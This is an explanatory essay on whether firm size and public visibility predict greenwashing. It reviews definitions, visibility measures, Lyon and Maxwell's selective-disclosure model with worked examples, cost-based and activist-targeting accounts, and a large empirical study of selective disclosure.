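# Firm size and public visibility as predictors of greenwashing

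## What greenwashing and visibility mean, and why the prediction is disputed

Greenwashing is communication that makes a company's environmental record look better than it is, either through false claims or by leaving out the bad parts. It can appear in an advertisement, a product label, an annual report or a pledge about emissions decades away. Scholars in management, economics and accounting have written about it since the 1990s, and some have studied which companies do it most. They disagree about whether larger and more visible companies greenwash more or less. *The Means and End of Greenwash* (Lyon and Montgomery, 2015), a review of the field, lists both "low visibility" and "large size" among the company traits that drive greenwashing, citing a study for each.

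Large companies are usually the visible ones, so both entries can be right only if size and visibility differ in practice or the two studies measured different conduct. Both explanations are partly right, and distinguishing them requires careful definitions. The puzzle also extends beyond pollution. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) note in *Greenwash* that their economic analysis applies wherever an incomplete account might look hypocritical. A natural case is the safety claims that companies training the most capable AI models make under intense press attention.

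### Falsehood, selective disclosure and decoupling

The most direct way to greenwash is to make a false claim. Between late 2008 and late 2015, Volkswagen sold or leased more than 550,000 VW and Audi diesel cars in the United States under the slogan "Clean Diesel". It claimed in promotional material that the cars cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to respiratory disease, by 90 percent. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, alleged in a 2016 complaint that the cars emitted up to 4,000 percent more than the legal limit. According to the US government, software in the cars turned on the full pollution controls when it detected an official emissions test and disabled some of them in normal driving. Volkswagen agreed that year to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle with the FTC and other US authorities.

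Selective disclosure means publishing true but relatively harmless facts while withholding damaging ones. Lyon and Maxwell give the example of Royal Caribbean, a cruise line on a 2003 list of the worst greenwashers. The company cited its advanced wastewater treatment systems as a sign of environmental progress, but had installed them on only 3 of its 26 ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where state law imposed the strictest standards in the industry. True statements about the systems could therefore mislead readers about the fleet. Similarly, a US government program for voluntary greenhouse gas reporting let electric utilities report single successful projects without disclosing the company's overall performance. Lyon and Maxwell cite research showing that participating utilities reported reductions for 1995 to 2003 while their actual emissions rose, whereas utilities outside the program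 reduced their emissions.

Decoupling means publicly adopting a policy or commitment without carrying it out. DWS, an asset manager in the Deutsche Bank group, marketed itself as a leader in ESG investing, which means choosing investments partly on environmental, social and governance factors. It told clients that it followed a specific policy for doing so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that DWS had failed to implement parts of that policy adequately from August 2018 until late 2021 (*Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations*, 2023). DWS paid a $19 million penalty over the ESG statements, without admitting or denying the findings.

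These forms overlap. An organization theorist would call the DWS case decoupling, but the SEC treated it as something closer to a false claim, charging the firm with making misleading statements. The forms differ more clearly in what an outsider needs to detect them. Anyone with a list of ships could have caught Royal Caribbean, while catching DWS required examining how its investment staff worked, and catching Volkswagen required measuring exhaust on the road.

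Scholars also disagree about what counts as greenwashing. Lyon and Maxwell restrict it to selective disclosure, because activists typically complain about true information presented out of context and seldom about outright lies. Taken literally, that definition excludes the Volkswagen case, probably the most famous example. Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, define it as poor environmental performance combined with positive communication about that performance. They sort companies into "green" and "brown" by conduct and "vocal" and "silent" by communication, and the greenwashers are the vocal brown ones. Lyon and Montgomery object that this assumes someone can judge a company's whole record as good or bad. The definition also excludes exaggeration by companies that perform well. They prefer to count any communication that misleads people into overly positive beliefs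 about an organization's environmental performance, practices or products, whether deliberate or not. Montgomery, Lyon and Barg (2023), in *No End in Sight?*, kept that broad definition, which was useful because companies had since begun making "net zero" promises that nobody can yet check.

The broad definition seems the right one for comparing studies because it covers all three forms. But no measure is as broad as the definition, so two researchers can both study "greenwashing" and measure mostly different things.

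### What researchers count as visibility

Visibility has the same problem. At least four different things go under the name, and each has its customary measure.

| What is meant | Usual measure | What else the measure picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Logarithm of sales or of total assets; number of employees | Money and staff for writing reports; bureaucratic slowness |
| Press coverage | Number of news articles about the company | Scandals, which bring coverage of their own |
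| Analyst coverage | Number of financial analysts who publish forecasts about the company | Whether the company has listed shares at all |
| Reputation | Rank or score in surveys of executives or the public | The success of earlier image-building |

(Researchers use logarithms because companies differ so enormously in size. On a logarithmic scale the step from $1 billion to $10 billion in sales counts for as much as the step from $10 billion to $100 billion.)

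Size and visibility tend to rise together. When a company has more customers and employees, more people will read a story about it, and more investors want analysts' forecasts. But a larger company isn't always better known. Few American companies match the grain trader Cargill in sales, yet the outdoor clothing company Patagonia, a small fraction of its size, is probably better known to the average shopper. Neither has listed shares, so both would score zero if visibility were measured by the number of stock analysts covering a company.

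Size is the easiest of the four to obtain and perhaps the worst proxy for visibility. Delmas and Burbano point out that large, old organizations change slowly, so a chief executive can announce a green policy in good faith and the rest of the company may take years to follow. This produces decoupling without any intent to deceive or impress an audience. They also note that more profitable companies can better absorb fines, lawsuits and reputational damage, and such companies may well be large. A regression of greenwashing on log sales could pick up both effects along with any effect of visibility.

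*When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) makes a further distinction that applies across the four kinds. It separates generic visibility, which is being well known in general, from domain-specific visibility, which is being watched on a particular issue. Walmart and Nike are both famous everywhere, but Walmart, as a huge employer, also attracts scrutiny over labor relations, while Nike attracts it over working conditions at its suppliers in developing countries. For environmental issues, the paper sorts industries by average sales, as a measure of generic visibility, and by average environmental impact, as a measure of domain-specific visibility. Petroleum refiners rank high on both and hotels low on both. Metal mining companies do great environmental damage but are mostly small, so a typical one has domain-specific visibility without the generic kind. Banks are the reverse;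 Deutsche Bank, for example, is a household name in much of the world, but its own operations pollute very little.

This distinction is useful, but the measure is somewhat awkward because environmental impact is damage rather than attention. Marquis and Toffel themselves cite a company whose paint dust caused trouble less because of the emissions themselves than because people could sense them. An equally harmful gas without color or smell could score the same and draw no complaints. Conversely, DWS belongs to a banking group, in an industry that this classification rates as low in environmental visibility, but it still came before a regulator over environmental claims.

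### Why theory gives two answers

Legitimacy pressure is the demand from outsiders that a company show it shares accepted values, and the usual assumption is that better-known companies face more of it. The reasoning goes back to the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, who asked in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why modern organizations take on so many formal departments, policies and programs. They argued that society comes to regard certain structures as proper, and that organizations that adopt them gain legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, whether or not the structures do any good. One of their examples is pollution, where organizations add environmental programs once these are expected. But the expected structures often get in the way of efficient work, so the organization keeps them for show, lets the real work go on separately, and relies on confidence and good faith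 rather than inspection.

A prediction about famous companies requires two more premises. The first is that outsiders put the most pressure on companies they have heard of. Delmas and Burbano give a reason to believe this about investors, since those who screen companies for social responsibility mostly analyze large listed ones, which therefore probably face more pressure to look green than small private ones do. The second, which Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger (2025) observe in *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing*, is that green communication costs less than investment in green technology. Together, the premises imply that visible companies will claim to be greener than they are.

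The prediction depends mainly on the premise about cost. A well-known company under pressure to look green can also become greener, and visibility would then lead to more environmental claims but no more deception.

The opposite prediction rests on detection risk, the chance that someone finds out a misleading claim and makes it public. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker's essay on law enforcement, *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). Becker assumed that people commit an offense if the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using the same time and resources elsewhere. He concluded that offenses would fall, "perhaps substantially, perhaps negligibly", as conviction became more likely or punishment harsher. He also reported a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction matters more than the severity of the sentence. If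 the same holds for companies, visibility should matter a good deal, because it raises the chance of being caught. Delmas and Burbano argue that activists and journalists target large companies with well-known brands because the public will pay attention to those companies.

Greenwashing often brings no legal penalty. The FTC brought 37 environmental advertising cases between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five. Writing before the Volkswagen and DWS penalties, Delmas and Burbano concluded that activists and the press were the main monitors and could inflict only reputational damage. These monitors also punish green claims more than pollution. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign, while Exxon, one of the most outspoken corporate skeptics of climate change, drew less attention from them. A visible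 company can therefore lower its risk by greenhushing, which means saying nothing even about its real environmental achievements.

The two predictions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a misleading claim brings a company a benefit B, outsiders expose it with probability p, and exposure costs the company L. The claim pays, on average, if

B > p × L.

Legitimacy pressure is a reason to think that B grows with visibility, and detection risk is a reason to think that p does. L probably grows too, since a famous company has more reputation to lose. These arguments don't establish whether B or the expected loss, pL, grows faster. In an invented example, an obscure company stands to gain $1 million from greenwashing, with a 5 percent chance of an exposure that would cost it $10 million. Its expected loss is $0.5 million, so it greenwashes. A famous company stands to gain $10 million, with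 a 20 percent chance of losing $100 million. Its expected loss is $20 million, so it refrains. But if exposure would cost the famous company only $40 million, perhaps because its customers forgive easily, the expected loss drops to $8 million and greenwashing becomes profitable. There are fuller models, including Lyon and Maxwell's, but anyone who predicts whether visibility increases or decreases greenwashing has to make some claim about these magnitudes.

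Marquis and Toffel try to do so by distinguishing between kinds of visibility. They expected heavy polluters to avoid selective disclosure because these companies can foresee close scrutiny of their environmental record. They were less confident that fame in general would have this effect. A prominent company may be powerful enough to resist outside pressure, and its managers face demands on more issues than they can attend to. So they expected generic visibility to deter selective disclosure only where activists and an informed public scrutinize companies on the environment. They tested this hypothesis on thousands of companies, and the final version of the study appeared as *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016). In terms of the inequality, fame may raise B but have little effect on p unless someone is checking what the company discloses.

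### More claims, wider gaps, more exposure

A researcher who reports that visible companies greenwash "more" could mean that they make more environmental claims, that the gap between their claims and their conduct is wider, or that they get caught more often. These meanings are easy to confuse, and whether visible companies greenwash more may depend on which one is used.

A hypothetical famous company makes 100 environmental claims, 4 of them misleading, while ten obscure companies each make 10 claims, 2 of them misleading. If journalists and campaigners catch half of the famous company's misleading claims and a tenth of the others', the famous company has 2 exposed cases, as many as the ten obscure companies combined. It is the worst offender by number of exposed cases but the best behaved by share of claims that are misleading, at 4% against 20%.

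Most of the evidence concerns the gap. Lublóy and colleagues reviewed 111 studies that measured greenwashing at the company level. The more common approach looks for decoupling, typically by comparing a company's disclosure score, or the text of its reports, with a rating of its performance. Measures of selective disclosure are rarer. Marquis and Toffel's compares the share of relevant environmental indicators that a company publishes with the share of its environmental damage that those indicators cover. Lublóy and colleagues describe most such measures as hypothetical, meaning that a high score suggests greenwashing but doesn't identify anyone misled by a particular claim. They also say that the most widely used measure handles differences between industries poorly. This is a serious flaw when studying the effect of company size, because average size varies so much between industries.

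Only nine of the 111 studies used actual incidents. An exposed case is much better evidence that a company misled people, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it did not. Volkswagen was among the largest carmakers in the world and advertised its diesels as clean during the Super Bowl. For most of seven years its cars fell far short of its claims, but a researcher counting exposed cases would not have included it.

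## Formal models of when a watched company overclaims

Undetected greenwashing leaves no record, so models help identify which companies would have reason to try it. The inequality B > p × L is incomplete because it treats refraining as a single alternative. A company that decides against a misleading claim can either admit its bad news or say nothing. Lyon and Maxwell built what they believed to be the first economic model of greenwashing around this three-way choice. They conclude that tougher punishment reduces greenwashing and makes some companies more open but others more secretive.

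### The rules of the model

A company with publicly traded shares has two activities that affect the environment, each of which succeeds with probability r. A success is worth u to the company, and a failure is worth a smaller amount d. Everyone knows r from the start and will eventually learn both outcomes. Before then, the manager learns each outcome with probability θ and tries to keep the share price as high as possible, perhaps because a bonus depends on it.

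The manager can withhold facts but cannot lie, because outsiders can verify anything the company publishes. Investors know this and price the shares at the company's expected value, given what the manager has published and what a manager in that position would probably hide.

The model also includes an activist, who investigates whenever a company publishes one success and nothing about its other activity. With probability α, the investigation produces proof of everything the manager knew. If the manager was hiding a failure, the activist then runs a campaign that costs the company P. A company is not penalized if it didn't know how its other activity had gone, or if it hid two failures without publishing a success. The penalty is for hypocrisy rather than pollution, which is consistent with how activists treated BP and Exxon.

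The activist has to investigate before the outcomes become public. Afterward, anyone can see that an activity failed, but not whether the manager knew this while advertising the other activity's success.

### The one position with a real choice

The manager can be in any of six positions. The percentages below are for a company with r = 0.4 and θ = 0.5.

| What the manager knows | Probability | Example | What the manager publishes |
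|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | r²θ² | 4% | Both successes |
| One success, other outcome unknown | 2rθ(1 − θ) | 20% | The success |
| Nothing | (1 − θ)² | 25% | Nothing |
| One failure, other outcome unknown | 2(1 − r)θ(1 − θ) | 30% | Nothing |
| Two failures | (1 − r)²θ² | 9% | Nothing |
| One success and one failure | 2r(1 − r)θ² | 12% | Depends on the penalty |

In the first five positions, the manager publishes any successes and keeps quiet about any failures. Publishing a success raises the share price, and publishing a failure lowers it because investors value an activity they know nothing about at more than d. This strategy carries no risk of a penalty.

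In the model, a manager who knows of one success and one failure can publish both, publish only the success, or publish nothing. Publishing only the success is overclaiming, the one choice that counts as greenwashing. Royal Caribbean was in roughly this manager's position with its wastewater systems.

Overclaiming can work even on sophisticated investors, because the overclaimer's report looks exactly like that of a company that has one success and really doesn't know the rest of its record. In the example, 20% of companies are in that position and 12% have mixed records. If all the companies with mixed records overclaim, three in eight single-success reports are greenwashing. Investors can't tell which, so they mark down all the companies that issue such reports, and the overclaimers gain at the honest companies' expense. A researcher who has only the published reports couldn't tell them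 apart either.

### How the penalty changes the choice

Lyon and Maxwell capture the incentives in one ratio:

η = αP / (u − d).

The numerator is the expected penalty for overclaiming. The denominator is the most a company could gain by hiding a failure, which it would get only if investors were certain that the hidden activity had succeeded.

The actual gain is smaller. Let q be the probability that investors attach to success in an activity about which the company has published nothing. Either the manager never learned the outcome, or the manager learned that the activity had failed and hid it. If investors expect every company with a mixed record to overclaim, it follows that

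q = r(1 − θ) / (1 − rθ),

which is always lower than r. The manager's three options are then worth:

- u + d for publishing both outcomes
- u + d + q(u − d) − αP for publishing only the success
- 2d + 2q(u − d) for publishing nothing

Overclaiming beats full disclosure if q is greater than η, and it beats silence if q is less than 1 − η. (Lyon and Maxwell write equivalent conditions in terms of r and θ.) Overclaiming therefore appeals most to companies for which investors have middling expectations. A company gains little by hiding a failure that investors already expect, or by announcing a success they already expect, and in the second case silence also avoids the investigation.

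A company with a mixed record behaves as follows:

- At η = 0 it always overclaims, whatever its r and θ.
- Between 0 and 1/2, it publishes both outcomes if r is low, overclaims if r is middling and says nothing if r is high. Near the boundaries it randomizes between overclaiming and the neighboring option.
- Between 1/2 and 1, it never overclaims with certainty, because q cannot be both above η and below 1 − η. It may still overclaim some of the time, but only if θ is above 2 − 1/η.
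- At 1 or above, it never overclaims. It publishes both outcomes if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and says nothing if r is above that.

Managers randomize because overclaiming would be worthwhile if investors trusted reports of a single success, but not if investors expected every company with a mixed record to overclaim. Another interpretation is that a certain share of otherwise identical companies overclaim.

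A company that discloses fully shows investors one success in two activities. If it stays silent, investors put the chance of success in each activity at q. Silence is therefore better for the share price whenever q is above one half, which is equivalent to r being above the threshold 1/(2 − θ).

The threshold rises with θ because investors are more suspicious of silence from a company that ought to know its own record. As θ approaches 1, companies with mixed records move toward full disclosure at any positive penalty. At η = 0.04 and r = 0.4, for example, a company with θ = 0.5 always overclaims, while one with θ = 0.99 does so only about 15% of the time. Lyon and Maxwell use this to argue for public policies that encourage environmental management systems, which are a company's internal procedures for measuring and managing its impact. Their argument holds even if such a system doesn't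 reduce pollution, as long as it informs the manager and investors know this. But the manager in the model has no reason to install one, since it removes the excuse of ignorance. AI developers may have the same excuse, since they often don't fully know how safe their own models are.

### An obscure company and a famous one

Suppose a failure is worth nothing and a success is worth $10 million, so u − d is 10. An activist who investigates an obscure company has a 10% chance of exposing it (α = 0.1), and exposure costs the company $4 million (P = 4). The company's expected penalty is $0.4 million, so η is 0.04. For a famous company, u − d is also 10, but an activist who investigates has a 50% chance of exposing it, and exposure costs the company $16 million. Its expected penalty is $8 million, so η is 0.8. The managers of both companies learn the outcome of each activity half the time (θ =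 0.5).

When η is 0.8, a company overclaims only if θ is above 2 − 1/0.8, or 0.75. With θ at 0.5, the famous company therefore never overclaims. The threshold of 1/(2 − 0.5), about 0.67, then separates full disclosure from silence, as it would if η were 1 or more.

The table gives the value of each option to a company with a mixed record, in millions of dollars after the expected penalty. These values hold if investors correctly anticipate what such a company will do. The last two rows describe a famous company that also has ten times as much to gain, with u − d at 100.

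| Company | η | r | Publish both | Overclaim | Say nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 0.04 | 0.4 | 10 | 12.1 | 5 | Overclaim |
| Obscure | 0.04 | 0.8 | 10 | 16.3 | 13.3 | Overclaim |
| Famous | 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 5 | Publish both |
| Famous | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 12.7 | Say nothing |
| Famous, larger gain | 0.08 | 0.4 | 100 | 117 | 50 | Overclaim |
| Famous, larger gain | 0.08 | 0.8 | 100 | 158.7 | 133.3 | Overclaim |

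If fame raises only the penalty and the chance of exposure, greenwashing disappears, but the public learns more only about the company with r = 0.4. The company with r = 0.8 used to publish its success and now publishes nothing, which is a form of greenhushing. Lyon and Maxwell call companies like it "uninformed greens" and warn activists who want more disclosure against targeting them. Some evidence suggests that real companies go quiet under attack.

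If fame also raises the gain tenfold, both companies overclaim again. The famous company's η is still twice the obscure company's, because fame raises the expected penalty twentyfold and the gain only tenfold. But doubling η at these levels changes neither company's choice, so a study that compared them would find no effect of fame.

The effect can also go the other way. Suppose a single campaign could ruin the obscure company, costing it $80 million. Its η would be 0.8 even with a 10% chance of exposure, so it would refrain while the famous company with the larger gain went ahead. Something like this may happen in practice. A researcher quoted in Smith School of Business' *Sniffing Out Tweets that Fail the Green Smell Test* suggests that large companies operating in several regions may be able to offset bad publicity in one region with greenwashing in another, while smaller companies may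 suffer unduly harsh consequences.

Like the simple inequality, the fuller model does not settle whether visibility encourages or discourages greenwashing, because η rises with visibility only if αP grows by a larger factor than u − d. However, α is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so it can at most double for a company that already has a 50% chance of exposure. Among companies that outsiders already watch closely, more visibility would therefore have to act mainly through the sums at stake, P and u − d, and changes in those could favor either honesty or greenwashing.

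### Where visibility comes in

Neither visibility nor size is a parameter of the model. The example's links from them to α, P and u − d are an interpretation, and Lyon and Maxwell make only some of those links themselves. They define α as the overall probability that the activist audits, detects and successfully punishes a greenwashing company, and they connect it to public attention when discussing the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Research by Dennis Patten had found that major oil companies, on average, doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports after the spill. Exxon had little choice, but other companies also expanded their coverage. Lyon and Maxwell attribute this to greater scrutiny of the whole industry, meaning a higher α and therefore a higher η. They don't connect public attention to the penalty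 or the gain in the same way.

The oil company evidence is weaker than it looks, because the companies could have filled the doubled space with good news. Patten's article discussed the result in terms of legitimacy theory, which also predicts longer reports. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing whether the companies had started publishing failures they used to withhold.

A 2009 study by Reid and Toffel provides better support. It examined the Carbon Disclosure Project, through which institutional investors press companies to reveal their emissions and climate strategies. Shareholder resolutions against a company made it more likely to disclose, especially in environmentally sensitive industries such as oil and utilities. This fits the prediction that pressure makes dirtier, well-informed companies more open, but the study covers only whether companies disclosed, not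 whether they did so selectively.

Visibility could also enter through r. In a note, *Tweetjacked* (Lyon and Montgomery, 2013) treats r as the company's reputation, meaning the share of its past environmental projects that succeeded. If so, heavy penalties would push a company famous for being green, which has a high r, toward silence, and one famous for pollution, which has a low r, toward full disclosure. Two equally famous companies could therefore respond to the same scrutiny in opposite ways.

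Size may also matter through θ. Large companies are presumably more likely to have staff and systems for measuring their environmental impact. If investors know this, such companies would find it harder to pass off silence about a failure as ignorance, even if nobody watched them more closely.

These results complicate simple regressions. Under heavy penalties and with θ at 0.5, a company with r = 0.65 publishes 0.76 outcomes on average across all six positions. A company with r = 0.70 publishes only 0.60, because it has crossed the threshold into silence. Lyon and Maxwell think such reversals help explain why some studies had found more environmental disclosure from heavy polluters and others from cleaner companies. They advise researchers to include activist pressure, environmental performance and an interaction term that lets the effect of pressure depend on performance.

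### Why talk may be cheaper for large companies

*Walking and Talking Corporate Social Responsibility* (Wickert, Scherer and Spence, 2016) bases its explanation on how organizational costs vary with company size, not on activists or penalties. Corporate social responsibility (CSR) covers a company's social commitments as well as its environmental ones. The article distinguishes CSR talk (image-building and symbolic documentation) from CSR walk (putting policies, structures and procedures into practice). It argues that talk has a relatively low cost for large companies, while implementation has a relatively low cost for small ones. Large companies therefore tend to communicate more than they implement (the "large firm implementation gap"), while small companies tend to implement more than they communicate (the "small firm communication gap").

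In a hypothetical example, a small manufacturer has sales of $5 million. A sustainability report would cost it $100,000, or 2% of sales, because nobody on the staff has ever written one. Switching to a cleaner supplier would take the owner a few phone calls and $10,000. A multinational with a thousand times the sales can produce a report for $2 million, or 0.04% of sales. Switching suppliers would cost it $10 million if the cost rose in proportion to sales, but the need to coordinate dozens of subsidiaries triples that to $30 million. A report therefore costs the small company ten times as much as switching suppliers, while it costs the multinational one-fifteenth as much.

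The idea grew out of a qualitative study of Swiss multinationals and smaller Swiss companies, *Organizing Corporate Social Responsibility in Small and Large Firms* (Baumann-Pauly, Wickert and colleagues, 2013). It concluded that smaller companies were not necessarily less advanced in organizing CSR. Their characteristics helped them build CSR into their core business but held back external reporting, while the characteristics of large companies had the opposite effects. The study ended by sketching an explanation based on relative organizational costs, which the 2016 article developed into a full conceptual model. The Swiss findings are therefore a reason to take the cost explanation seriously, but not an independent test of it.

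The cost account mostly concerns decoupling, whereas Lyon and Maxwell model selective disclosure. A multinational could publish all its bad figures and still fail to carry out its own policies. The cost account also doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive. Delmas and Burbano make a similar point about slow-moving organizations, but the cost account adds that small companies may have the opposite problem.

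The version of the Lyon–Maxwell model in which fame raises the risks of overclaiming but not the gain predicts that small, obscure companies will overclaim and large, famous ones will hold back. The cost account predicts the reverse. Both predict a gap between words and deeds at a large company that few people have heard of, and little or no gap at a small company with a famous brand. Because size and fame usually go together, a regression on company size mostly uses cases where the two explanations conflict. If both are partly right, its coefficient shows only which effect was stronger in that sample, and an estimate near zero could result from two large effects that offset each other. Comparing equally large companies that differ in how closely outsiders watch them would be more informative.

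The most obvious omission from the cost account is the cost of getting caught. A press release that costs little to write may still prove expensive if it provokes a campaign against the company. Adding the expected penalty αP to the cost of communication would narrow the large company's cost advantage, but only where someone checks its claims.

### Activists who choose their targets

The activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model follows a fixed rule of investigating every suspicious report, whoever published it. Lyon and Maxwell chose this rule partly because economists had no accepted theory of what activists want. Real campaigners have limited budgets and pick their targets. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) models this choice, along with the steps a company can take in advance to make itself a less likely target.

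Abito, Diermeier and Besanko (2019), in *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition*, find that strategic activists choosing between companies in different industries are likely to focus on the one with the weaker reputation or the greater sensitivity to its reputation. This helps to explain why activists sometimes campaign against a consumer brand over harm that its suppliers cause. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016) describes how activists reached some companies that were too costly to target, or that had little to fear from a campaign, by going after their supply and distribution chains instead.

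If that is right, α and P are not independent. A company that would suffer badly from a campaign is also more likely to face one, so η should be especially high for well-known consumer brands. It could be low for an equally large company that sells to other businesses, or one powerful enough to withstand a campaign. Sensitivity to reputation may then predict restraint better than size does.

Strategic activists also make it harder to eliminate greenwashing. If investigations cost money and activists care only about successful exposures, they will stop investigating once they expect to find nothing. Companies could then resume overclaiming. Lyon and Maxwell's fixed rule avoids this problem by having the activist investigate even when no company would overclaim.

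### Companies that change their conduct

Lyon and Maxwell also treat a company's conduct as fixed. The company can change what it reveals about its two activities but cannot spend money to make them succeed. The model therefore leaves out the most welcome response to scrutiny, which is to become cleaner.

*Bad Greenwashing, Good Greenwashing* (Wu, Zhang and Xie, 2020) models the CSR spending choices of a company that cares only about profit and one that also cares about the social good. Consumers can see only some of what either company does. When they see little, the profit-driven company spends on visible initiatives to pass for the responsible one and neglects those consumers can't see. This misleads buyers but raises total CSR spending. Enough transparency ends the imitation. In some cases it also leads the responsible company to spend extra on visible initiatives to set itself apart,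 though this extra spending shrinks as transparency increases further.

*Greenwashing Under Competition* adds advertising and competition between companies. The profit-driven company greenwashes when advertising strongly influences consumers. When the influence is moderate, the responsible company overinvests to deter imitation, and when it is weak, the two companies behave differently without overinvestment. When transparency is low, greenwashing persists if competition is weak, but if competition is intense, the responsible company overinvests enough to prevent it.

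Neither model has a variable for fame, but a famous company plausibly has both more persuasive advertising and more people examining its conduct. The advertising would encourage greenwashing and the examination would discourage it, so letting companies choose their conduct doesn't settle whether fame increases or reduces greenwashing. It does allow a visible company to mislead the public more while also doing more for the environment, which Lyon and Maxwell's model excludes. A measure of the gap between disclosure and performance could miss this, because the gap stays the same if the company's visible spending improves its performance rating as much as its disclosure score.

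### Managers who lie

Lyon himself later found the 2011 definition of greenwashing too narrow. In their 2015 review, Lyon and Montgomery note that it covers only verifiable information and leaves out vague claims and visual imagery, such as a Shell advertisement showing flowers sprouting from a smokestack. It also leaves out promises such as net-zero targets. Economists call a claim with nothing to back it up "cheap talk" and generally expect sophisticated audiences to ignore it. Companies still make such claims, so presumably some of their audience is less skeptical.

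Outright lies are a bigger problem for the model, because they can be profitable in positions that count as safe in it. Suppose the manager of the famous company, with r = 0.4 and a gain of $10 million, knows that both activities failed. Silence leaves the company worth $5 million. If the manager invented one success and investors believed it, the company would be worth $14 million, or $6 million after the expected penalty of $8 million. Lying would be profitable, even though the same penalty is more than enough to stop the company from hiding a single failure. Investors would eventually become suspicious of such reports, which would reduce the gain. The law also tends to punish false claims more severely than omissions, so a model that allowed lying would need a separate, larger P for it.

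## Studies that compare large and small companies

Studies of companies seem to disagree about size as much as the theories do. In the largest study, size made no detectable difference to how selectively companies disclosed. A meta-analysis of 45 studies found that larger companies stated more ambitious environmental intentions but reduced their environmental damage no more than smaller ones. Among the 100 largest American companies, the biggest had the smallest gap between what they said and how they were rated. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured greenwashing and which companies they treated as comparable.

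### Measuring what companies leave out

The largest study is *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, which covers 4,750 listed companies with headquarters in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou wanted to measure how far a company's published environmental figures misrepresent its whole record. They bought data from Trucost, a firm that estimates the environmental damage companies do, and used this formula:

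selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators published − share of estimated damage that those indicators cover

An indicator is a pollutant that a company releases or a natural resource that it consumes. Trucost tracks more than 700 indicators and decides which are relevant to a company based on the company's industries. A disclosure counts only if it gives a quantity for the company's worldwide operations.

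The paper's example is a railroad that publishes figures for 22 of its 27 relevant pollutants. It looks very open because its share of indicators is 22/27, or 0.81, but those 22 pollutants account for only 51% of its estimated damage, so its score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. The five missing pollutants, which might include methane and ammonia, account for the other 49%.

Scores range from almost −1 to almost +1. A company gets a negative score if it publishes few figures but includes the ones that matter most. It scores zero if it publishes everything or nothing.

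A company that disclosed nothing scored zero, which counted as more selective than the sample average of −0.10. Such companies were probably common, since in the study's 2012 version the average company published figures for only 4.7% of its relevant indicators, covering 15.3% of its estimated damage. However, excluding the companies that disclosed nothing barely changed the results.

A harder problem is that the same disclosure can earn very different scores. Suppose a cement maker has 20 relevant indicators, and greenhouse gases do 80% of its damage. If it publishes only its greenhouse gas emissions, it scores 0.05 − 0.80 = −0.75. A company that makes the same disclosure, but does only 30% of its damage through greenhouse gases, scores −0.25. If companies report greenhouse gases more often than other pollutants, which seems likely, some heavy polluters will look candid only because their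 most damaging pollutant is also the one companies usually report. The study compares companies within broad industries, which should remove some but not all of this effect.

### Three answers about size from one set of data

In the raw data, larger companies disclosed less selectively. The correlation between the logarithm of sales and selective disclosure was −0.24. But in a regression that also included estimated environmental damage, industry and various traits of the company and its home country, the coefficient on log sales was −0.005, with a standard error of 0.005. That is no detectable effect. (These figures come from the open working version. The published article has the same sample, years and main finding.)

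The estimate is also fairly precise. For a tenfold increase in sales, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to +0.01, while the standard deviation of the scores is 0.23. The study therefore had enough data to detect a large effect if there were one.

Environmental damage did predict selective disclosure. A company one standard deviation higher on estimated damage scored about 0.10 lower on selective disclosure, nearly half a standard deviation. Larger companies tend to do more damage, so comparing companies with equal damage removes most of the apparent effect of size. In a check using the paper's own correlations, holding only damage constant shrinks the correlation between sales and selective disclosure from −0.24 to about −0.05.

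Marquis, Toffel and Zhou conclude that polluters disclose more representatively because outsiders scrutinize them. But their damage variable comes from Trucost, which estimates a company's environmental damage from its revenue. Trucost divides that revenue among 464 industries, multiplies the revenue in each by the industry's typical emissions per dollar, and puts a price on the result, such as $31 per ton of greenhouse gas. If two companies have the same mix of businesses and one has ten times the sales, its estimated damage is ten times as large regardless of its actual emissions, so the damage variable is partly a second measure of size.

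This changes the meaning of the coefficient on sales. If two companies have equal estimated damage but unequal sales, the larger one must be in a cleaner line of business. The coefficient of −0.005 thus compares, for example, a large cosmetics maker with a small fertilizer producer, both in the broad chemicals industry. Someone who asks whether large companies greenwash more than small ones probably wants to compare a large fertilizer producer with a small one.

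That comparison requires holding damage per dollar of sales constant. Write S for sales, D for estimated damage and I for damage per dollar, so that log D = log S + log I. If the regression gives a coefficient b on log S and c on log D, then

b log S + c log D = (b + c) log S + c log I.

The effect of size at a given damage per dollar is therefore b + c. The working version implies that c is about −0.048, which makes the sum about −0.053, or roughly ten times the coefficient on sales alone. (The approximation fails for companies with very little estimated damage, because of how the study handles values near zero.)

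| Companies compared | Change in selective disclosure for ten times the sales |
|---|---|
| All companies, with no controls | −0.06 |
| Companies with the same estimated damage, with the study's other controls | −0.01 |
| Companies with the same estimated damage per dollar, with the study's other controls | about −0.12 |

Which of the three figures to use depends on whether the additional damage that comes with size should count as part of size. For most purposes it should, since journalists and campaigners see a company's size and damage together. None of the figures suggests that larger companies are more selective.

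The overlap also weakens the paper's case that pollution matters and size does not, because the data can't separate their effects among companies with the same mix of businesses. Differences between countries are better evidence that scrutiny plays a role. Companies with high estimated damage had especially low scores in countries with more environmental groups per person, stronger civil liberties and political rights, or closer connections to the rest of the world. A quirk of greenhouse gas reporting wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, although companies in these countries may also have been under more pressure to report greenhouse gases in particular.

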